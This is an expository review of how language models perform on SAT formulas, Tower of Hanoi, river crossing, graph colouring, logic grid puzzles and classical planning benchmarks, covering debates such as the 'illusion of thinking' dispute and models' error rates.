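GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the strongest model that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its ADR on 3-SAT was 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50, but only about 20 percent of the 50-variable runs finished before the time limit. The 0.35 must refer to completed runs, since counting the unfinished ones as failures would put the score at 0.2 or lower. The result reflects what GPT-5 could do in the time allowed, and a longer limit might have raised it.

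On 2-SAT, GPT-5 remained highly consistent up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. It did much worse on 3-SAT, a harder class of problem, with the same prompt and number of variables. This is the clearest case in these experiments of accuracy following mathematical difficulty. Formula length may explain part of the difference, because a 2-SAT formula near its threshold has about one clause per variable, while the 3-SAT formulas had 3.5 to 4, each with an extra term. Although 2-SAT is in P, Claude Opus 4, a weaker model, failed on almost all 2-SAT pairs with more than ten variables.

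Zhang and colleagues also translated the 3-SAT pairs into *vertex cover*, the problem of choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them. The translation preserves the answer, but GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. The textbook translation uses two points for every variable and three for every clause, which would turn a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses into a network of 320 points. The longer description gives a model more to keep track of. Results on discrete packing problems were closer to those on the formulas, and across all the models, verdicts on a formula and on its packing version agreed 80 percent of the time.

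No published SAT test of this size appears to cover a model newer than GPT-5. The evidence on larger formulas therefore ends with a model more than a year old, at a point where most of its runs timed out.

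## Tower of Hanoi and river crossing: a disputed collapse

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure, whereas a logic formula tests whether it can find a short solution. A simple rule gives every next move in the puzzle, but the full solution can run to thousands of moves. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models solved small versions of this and three other puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. They called this a collapse and suggested that it reflected a fundamental barrier to general reasoning. Critics replied within days that the design of the test had caused much of the collapse.

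### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Tower of Hanoi starts with a stack of discs on the first of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player shifts the $n-1$ smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and shifts the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ discs take at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

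Tower of Hanoi can be solved without planning moves in advance. On every other turn, the smallest disc moves to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three. On the turns in between, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. The direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even.

In checker jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In river crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. The fourth puzzle was Blocks World, a standard planning benchmark about restacking blocks.

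Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and a simulator replayed every answer move by move. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

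On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. In river crossing, most models failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve.

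The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most of their token limit was unused. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution procedure in the prompt, expecting that following one would take much less work than devising one. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the procedure. The checker result is harder to interpret because the "algorithm" in that prompt was a general backtracking search that tries every possible move, so a model following it still had to search for the solution. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of both puzzles, gives more direct help by including solution strategies in its prompts.

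### Were the answers too long to write?

In a short comment titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. The comment credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first version assumed that a model had to repeat all its earlier moves at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven discs. Readers objected that models don't do this, and Lawsen revised the calculation.

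At about 10 tokens a move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution about 82,000. The 13-disc solution could not have fit within the 64,000-token limit, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above 12. But an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain failures at that size.

Lawsen also pointed to answers in which a model stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued. This may explain some failures, since the simulator would count an unfinished list of moves as wrong. Shojaee and colleagues replied that most mistakes came far too early for this to be the main cause. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten discs, within about the first 100 of 1,023.

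Replications support the view that token limits were not the main cause of the collapse. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) draws this conclusion from a Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer used up its 30,000-token allowance. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs upward.

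Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attributed those failures to the complexity of the puzzle itself. The number of moves could also explain them, because splitting the answer into short requests does not reduce how many moves the model has to get right. The model also had to work out from each half-finished position where it was in the procedure. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they began to struggle at four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

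### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen was right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. With a three-seat boat, at most five pairs can cross, but the original test included puzzles with six or more. It counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure, even a correct statement that they were impossible. Checking the puzzles with a solver beforehand would have revealed the problem, and Jain and Wetter screened their scheduling instances this way. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger puzzles, noting that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in a two-seat boat.

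That remaining failure is striking because six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, leave at most 128 arrangements to search. Some of the failure was due to execution errors. In a transcript for two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent both actors across and then said there was a problem, although both agents were still on the other bank and no rule had been broken. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few larger river-crossing puzzles in training, but they did not test this.

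Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each size. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-seat boat, so this newer model did not show the collapse at three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle has a simple repeating solution. Two pairs row over and one pair rows back until everyone has crossed, which takes 197 crossings. No actor ever leaves their agent, so the rule never comes into play. With three seats, two pairs no longer fit in the boat, so some pairs have to split up and few sequences work. Gemini did worst with five pairs and three seats, and it wrote the most on the four- and five-pair puzzles with the three-seat boat. The number of people was therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The model could repeat a simple pattern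 for about 200 crossings but often failed on a much shorter plan that required search.

### A program instead of a move list

Lawsen also objected to the form of the answer. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. They did this with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is plausible because this program is a textbook exercise.

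Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test how models reason through a puzzle, and that a familiar program would show little about that reasoning. The objection weakens their broader conclusion, because a model that can write the program has the procedure available. It does not change the result for direct generation, where the model has to write out the plan itself. If the model can state the procedure but not follow it to the end, it does not help someone who needs a correct list of equipment moves.

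### How a small error rate becomes a collapse

A model that knows the rule can still make occasional slips. Suppose, as for the clauses of a logic formula, that each move is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ discs is then

$$p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
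|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time solves 88 percent of seven-disc puzzles but only 2 percent of twelve-disc puzzles. This looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of discs, even though accuracy per move stays the same. The decline is smooth when plotted against the number of moves. Cutting the error rate to a tenth shifts the drop by only about 3.3 discs, because adding that many discs makes the solution ten times as long.

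Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with a required probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time has an even chance of making 693 moves without an error. For a 99 percent chance, the limit is 10 moves.

The steepness of a decline therefore shows little about how a model reasons. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, a study from April 2026, nevertheless assumes that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. Using nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and river crossing, it reports abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 percent, for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both since superseded. Longer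 reasoning did not reliably help.

The study places the collapse at the puzzle size where accuracy falls fastest. A model with a constant error rate of 0.1 percent would reach that point at about ten discs, while still solving 37 percent of the puzzles. The newer models' drops in accuracy may therefore show only that they still make occasional mistakes.

### When errors are not independent

A constant error rate does not fit the Apple results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five discs, which take 31 moves, but with twelve discs its first mistake came before move 50. If half of its twelve-disc answers had gone wrong by then, its error rate would have been about 1.4 percent per move. At that rate it would have solved only about 65 percent of the five-disc puzzles, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

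Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in how a model picks its next token caused the collapse. R1 collapsed at eight discs without this randomness, but with it solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. Randomness was therefore not the main problem. However, a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one, and a longer solution has more points where this can happen.

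Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over a long text until they tip the model toward a wrong token. They derive a formula for accuracy $a$ on a repetitive task of length $c$. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, the formula reduces to

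$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

This curve stays flat longer than the curve for independent errors, then drops more steeply. If both give 36 percent at ten discs, Raju and Netrapalli's formula gives 99.9 percent at eight discs and 83 percent at nine, compared with 77 and 60 percent for independent errors. They tested the general formula on eight kinds of task, using about 200,000 prompts to R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. It fitted many of the results well but failed completely in one case, while the formula for independent errors fitted poorly. So even a collapse too sharp to be explained by independent errors could come from small errors that build up gradually.

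Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause in the text a model has already written. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task takes no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns.

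Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models made more new errors when the history contained more of them, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. It did not appear in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

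Reasoning also greatly extended how much a model could do in one turn. GPT-5 completed up to 2,176 additions with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. However, a model can add numbers in any order, whereas each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

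### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a complete solution for 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and called it separately for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and a program passed both to the next call.

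For each move, the program collected at least three answers and continued until one was three votes ahead. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers agree, a required lead of $k$ votes gives a chance of completing $s$ moves of

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

At 99.9 percent accuracy per answer, the chance of completing the 20-disc puzzle is practically zero with a lead of one, 35 percent with a lead of two, and 99.9 percent with a lead of three.

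This calculation also assumes independent errors, but Meyerson and colleagues found that the model repeatedly made the same mistake on some moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long answers helped, because those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones.

When the model handled each move separately, its error rate hardly changed with the number of discs. This is good evidence that larger positions are not harder in themselves, and that much of the trouble in the Apple test came from carrying out a long sequence in one answer. The complexity of the position is therefore also unlikely to explain Gemini's failures in short requests, where the prompts did not supply this strategy.

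The method depends on a strategy that gives the right move from the current position alone. In the two-rack problem, sending the rack with the shorter trip first looks sensible but makes the other rack miss its deadline, and voting would still select that move if most copies of a model chose it.

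## Graph colouring and logic grids: what goes wrong inside an answer

A simulator can find the first wrong move in a Tower of Hanoi answer, but not the reason for it. Some causes are easier to trace in graph colouring, because a model that gets a rule wrong often states the false rule in its answer. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, looked for such rules in the answers of reasoning models and found that they accounted for many of the mistakes.

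### Exams as vertices, time slots as colours

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some of them, called edges. To colour it, a solver gives each vertex one of $k$ colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. An exam timetable has the same form. The exams are vertices, the time slots are colours, and an edge joins any two exams that share a student. Suppose a school has five exams and three slots:

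| Exam | Shares students with |
|---|---|
| Algebra | Biology, Chemistry |
| Biology | Algebra, Chemistry, Drama |
| Chemistry | Algebra, Biology, Drama |
| Drama | Biology, Chemistry, Economics |
| Economics | Drama |

Algebra, Biology and Chemistry all clash with one another, so they take up all three slots. Drama clashes with Biology and Chemistry, so it has to share Algebra's slot. Economics can go in either of the other two.

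A program can check a timetable by looking once at each pair of events that can't share a time slot. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, notes that deciding whether a valid timetable exists is NP-complete for three or more colours, where each colour stands for a time slot.

### Edges that were never in the prompt

Heyman and Zylberberg's main test used 500 random graphs, each with eight vertices and 14 to 23 edges. The models had to colour each graph with four colours or declare it impossible. A valid colouring existed for 306 of the graphs. One version of the prompt listed edges between numbered vertices. The other described eight friends who were choosing shirts for a party and didn't want to match a friend. Each model answered every prompt five times.

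The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. Claude was wrong on more than 10 percent of the colourable graphs in the numbered version and more than 20 percent in the shirt version. At their highest effort settings, o3-mini and Grok made no errors on the numbered version. On the shirt version, o3-mini made two errors and Grok made five in 2,500 answers. Both made many more errors at lower settings. In almost every case, the most common error was to call a colourable graph impossible to colour.

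Heyman and Zylberberg searched the models' written reasoning for edges that were not in the prompt. Where the company hides the reasoning, they used the explanation in the final answer if it was detailed enough. They then checked whether the false edges would have made the graph impossible to colour. This was true of 33 of R1's 39 false "impossible" answers in the numbered version and 15 of Gemini's 16 in the shirt version. For Grok at low effort, it was true of only 17 of 143 in the numbered version, so most of its errors had another cause or left no trace the search could find.

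A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that didn't rely on it. The models most often invented an edge between the last two vertices, 6 and 7, or between the last two friends, George and Heather. The researchers generated 400 colourable graphs that lacked this edge and would be impossible to colour if it were added. Almost all the models made more errors on these than on 400 other colourable graphs with the same numbers of edges. This is good evidence that the invented edges caused errors, although choosing graphs this way may also have favoured slightly more constrained ones, which could account for part of the increase.

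The same problem appeared on graphs with 12 vertices and six colours, where o3-mini and Grok at high effort were wrong at most a few percent of the time. Most of their false "impossible" answers included an invented edge that, if real, would have made the answer correct. For Grok in the numbered version, however, this was true of only 9 of 24 false "impossible" answers.

In an earlier paper, Heyman and Zylberberg had blamed errors on failures of search. R1 and o1-mini made more errors on graphs that are difficult to colour one vertex at a time without going back, but those graphs also tended to have more edges. When the researchers compared graphs with equal numbers of edges, both models made fewer errors on the ones that were harder to colour this way. They could not explain the reversal, and they tested only these two models. Still, the result is evidence against search failure as the main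 cause. Inventing an edge is an execution error, because the prompt lists every edge.

### What a false rule does to a sound search

Suppose a planner wrongly believes that Algebra and Drama share a student. Algebra, Biology, Chemistry and Drama would then all clash with one another and need four slots. The planner correctly concludes from these clashes that three slots are not enough, but the school does have a valid three-slot timetable. More searching with the same false clash would lead to the same wrong answer.

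An invented rule can exclude valid timetables, but it can't make an invalid one acceptable. A school can still use a timetable that obeys the false rule as well as the real ones, although it may be longer than necessary. This explains why models that invent edges mostly give false "impossible" answers rather than invalid colourings. Forgetting a real clash, by contrast, allows timetables that break a rule. Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for forgotten edges, which are much harder to spot in a text, but the small number of invalid colourings suggests that they were less common than invented ones.

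A similar asymmetry applies to individual steps of a search. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) considers a program that asks a neural network at each step whether to continue or turn back. If the network fails to recognise a dead end, the program wastes time but can still find a solution later. If the network wrongly abandons a promising branch, the solution may be lost. With a probability $\alpha$ of this mistake at each of $M$ choices leading to a solution, the chance of keeping that path open is

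$$(1-\alpha)^M.$$

If a program has a 2 percent chance of departing from a particular solution at each of 30 choices, it has about a 55 percent chance of reaching that solution. Its overall chance of solving the instance may be higher, because an instance can have other solutions.

### When models check their own answers

Checking a colouring is much easier than finding one, so a model might be able to catch its own mistakes. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4, a non-reasoning model, on 100 small graphs. GPT-4 proposed a colouring, criticised it in a separate request, and tried again until it approved its own answer or ran out of attempts. In other versions, a program checked the colouring instead.

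| Procedure | Graphs solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 16 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 2 |
| A program says only whether the answer is right | 38 |
| A program lists every edge that breaks the rule | 34 |
| GPT-4 gets the original question up to 15 times, and a program accepts the first correct answer | 40 |
| The same, up to 25 times | 44 |

Self-checking made the results worse because GPT-4 rejected almost every colouring, and the procedure discarded correct answers and continued to worse ones. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing an edge that did not exist. When Stechly and colleagues asked it to reason step by step before judging, it rejected only 71 of the 118, but the full procedure then solved no graphs.

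GPT-4 gained little from detailed feedback, and did at least as well when it just received the question again. Even so, it solved only 40 graphs with 15 attempts at each. If it had a 16 percent chance on every graph at each attempt, it would have solved about 93, so it must have had almost no chance on many of the graphs it failed.

More recent reasoning models often check their work without being asked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of answers from Qwen3 models and 73 percent from the DeepSeek R1 family. They tested 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that included 3-SAT and Sudoku. They measured the gain from a separate check as the percentage of approved answers that were correct minus the percentage of all answers that were correct. For example, if a model solves 60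 percent of problems and 65 percent of the answers it approves are correct, the gain is 5 percentage points.

The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained very little from checking their own answers. Unlike GPT-4, they typically erred by approving wrong answers. Models from other families were more useful as checkers, especially when their solutions did not resemble those of the model under review. Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate self-check adds little because these models already check their work while solving the problem.

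That built-in checking rarely corrects a wrong answer either. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when eight reasoning models solved mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of their reflections confirmed the previous answer. Confirmation is appropriate when the answer is correct, but usually fewer than 2 percent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

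Self-checking can work much better if the model has to apply the rules one at a time. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model, to check its plans for restacking blocks. For each action, it had to look up the conditions, check that they held and write down the resulting position. With a majority vote over five checks, the success rate rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent, close to the 91.5 percent that the model reached with a perfect checker. On a similar set of problems, a general instruction to reason through the plan, without checking each action, raised the success rate only from 56.1 to 57.5 percent. Training can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after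 practising this specifically.

GPT-4's collapse therefore does not hold for language models in general, but an extra round of self-checking still added little for the open reasoning models of 2025. None of these experiments tested the leading commercial models of 2026, which may be better at checking their own answers.

### Logic grids and the growth of difficulty

Logic grid puzzles show how accuracy changes over a much wider range of sizes. The task in a typical puzzle is to work out who lives in each house in a row, what they drink and what their hobby is, from clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the musician". For *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles, with two to six houses and two to six attributes. They started each puzzle from a random solution, listed clues that were true of it, then removed clues as long as a solver confirmed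 that the rest allowed no other solution.

They measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of possible grids. With $N$ houses, each attribute can be arranged in $N!$ ways, so $M$ attributes allow

$$(N!)^M$$

grids. That makes 216 for three houses and three attributes, and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for six of each. The second measure is the average number of conflicts that the solver Z3 meets over 32 runs. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only direct deduction, without guessing.

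| Model | Under 10³ grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

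The scores for o1 are the best of three runs, so they somewhat overstate how well it does. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the table does not show how current models would do.

Accuracy also fell as the number of conflicts in Z3 rose, and most models did poorly beyond about 20. Lin and colleagues did not hold length constant, so this may not contradict Verma's finding that solver conflicts did not predict errors on logic formulas. A six-by-six puzzle has 36 cells to fill in, compared with four in a two-by-two puzzle, and more clues to read and remember.

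A rough calculation suggests that the number of cells does not fully explain why larger puzzles are harder. The smallest group of puzzles averages about eight cells, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score there corresponds to 98 percent accuracy per cell if errors are independent. At that rate, it would solve more than half of the largest puzzles, which average 29 cells, but it solved only 1 percent. The larger puzzles must have been harder per cell, either because they needed more search or because each cell took a longer chain of deductions.

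Increasing model size helped mainly on small puzzles. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters doubled Llama's score in the easiest group, but raised it by only 1.5 points on puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ possible grids and didn't improve it on the largest ones.

Sampling more answers helped GPT-4o a great deal when there was a way to pick out the correct one. Its overall score rose from 31.7 percent with one answer to 38.0 percent with a majority vote over 32. With 128 answers, at least one was correct for 69.1 percent of the puzzles. Lin and colleagues treat this as a theoretical ceiling because they used the known solution to pick the correct answer, but each puzzle has only one solution, so a program that checks the clues would pick the same one. Asking GPT-4o to look for its own mistakes raised its score only to 33.0 percent, and asking a second time lowered it to 32.1 percent.

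Longer reasoning made the biggest difference on the hardest puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o, and solved 17 percent of the largest ones. Even with 128 tries at each of these, GPT-4o got at least one right answer on only 7 percent. o1-preview's reasoning grew by about 400 tokens per Z3 conflict up to 20 conflicts, then levelled off above 30, where it may have reached its limit.

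The explanations that o1 showed to users were often incomplete, even when its answer was correct. In one example, it ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob and put him in house 3 without mentioning house 2. The hidden reasoning may have ruled out house 2, or the model may have guessed.

### Matching the remedy to the error

Success rates alone would not show that GPT-4o struggles with medium-sized grids for a different reason than R1 struggles with colouring. On medium-sized grids, at least one of GPT-4o's samples was often right, so an outside check would help it. On the largest grids, its samples rarely included a right answer, and searching further through longer reasoning was more promising.

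R1 needed to track the edges more accurately. A program that checks finished colourings would not catch R1's false "impossible" answers, because they contain no colouring. More reasoning may still help if it lets a model recheck its claims against the prompt. Heyman and Zylberberg saw models correct edges they had invented.

A user could also ask for the specific rules behind a claim of impossibility. In the exam example, the planner would have to list the six clashes among Algebra, Biology, Chemistry and Drama. A program could then check each one against the school's records, and it would find five of the clashes but no student taking both Algebra and Drama.

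## Classical planning: from failure on small tasks to parity with planners

Planning involves working out which actions to take and how many, as well as arranging them, whereas a school drawing up an exam timetable knows its exams in advance and only has to place them. In 2023, language models did so badly on small planning tasks that many researchers concluded they could not plan. By 2026, the best model solved about as many large tasks as the programs that win planning competitions.

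### Actions, states and goals

*Classical planning* is the simplest form of the problem. Every action has a known outcome, nothing changes unless the planner acts, and time matters only as the order of the actions. A task consists of an initial state (the facts that hold at the start), a set of actions, and a goal (the facts that must hold at the end). Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the planner can use it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false.

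Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file defines the kinds of facts and the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In Blocksworld, a robot hand restacks blocks one at a time. Lifting block x off block y looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
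  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that starts with the first half of the goal puts C on the table and A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. The resulting plan is valid but takes ten actions. The shortest plan takes six: lift C off A, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B.

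*Satisficing* planning accepts any valid plan, however long, while *optimal* planning requires a shortest one and can be much harder. Any solvable Blocksworld task can easily be solved by putting every block on the table and building the towers from the bottom up, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard.

### Small towers under other names

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans take 2 to 16 actions. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved about 34 percent of them (*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2023). People did much better on Blocksworld. On Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver parcels, GPT-4 solved at most 14 percent of tasks.

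*PlanBench* tested whether GPT-4 had solved its 34 percent by planning or because Blocksworld is a famous puzzle whose solutions look alike. It renamed the actions and facts, using misleading English words in one version of this "Mystery Blocksworld" and random strings in the other. Only the names change, so a conventional planner solves either version as easily as the original. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 4.3 percent of the tasks with misleading names and 2 percent of those with random names. *PlanBench* attributes GPT-4's earlier success to pattern matching, arguing that reasoning should have survived the renaming.

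Unfamiliar names can also hinder a model that does reason, as with the shuffled pigeonhole formulas, but they probably don't explain most of GPT-4's drop. In a later test, reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the translation back into the ordinary names, and it still solved only 10 percent of the problems.

Renaming can lower accuracy gradually. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the actions and facts in 40 Blocksworld tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5 percent of the tasks with no renaming, 47.5 percent with half the names replaced and 40 percent with all of them replaced. The additional failures were execution errors, either malformed actions or actions whose preconditions did not hold. Renaming did not change the length of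 the shortest plans.

Reasoning models did much better within two years of the first GPT-4 results. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, 52.8 percent with misleading names and 37.3 percent with random names. In the group's earlier tests without a translation, the best score with misleading names was 9 percent, from GPT-4 with a prompt that asked it to track the state after each action. But o1-preview solved only 23.6 percent of 110 larger tasks with ordinary names, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions.

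The o1-preview model also had trouble with impossible goals. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small tasks impossible by adding a contradictory demand to each. The model recognised 27 as impossible but wrote out a full plan for 54. When the names in the tasks were random strings, it also called 11.5 percent of solvable tasks impossible.

### Parity on 360 new tasks

The strongest evidence that models have caught up with planners comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp first released in November 2025 and revised in 2026 with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the tasks in training. The tasks were far larger than those in *PlanBench*, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

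Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It generated plans directly, with one attempt per task and no tools. VAL, a standard validation program, checked every plan. The three conventional planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which won two tracks of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the whole test with every name replaced by a random string.

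| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan without outside help. GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, which came out in the same year. Some of the valid plans were several hundred actions long.

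Gemini 3.1 Pro is better described as matching Scorpion Maidu than as beating it, because its lead of 11 tasks is small and it had only one attempt at each task. Differences of a few tasks may be chance, since some scores rose after the renaming, which is unlikely to have made the tasks easier. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random ones.

The lead also depends on the mix of domains:

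| Domain | Task | Best planner (of 45) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners, then tighten nuts at a gate | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches around allergies | 31 | 38 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 30 |
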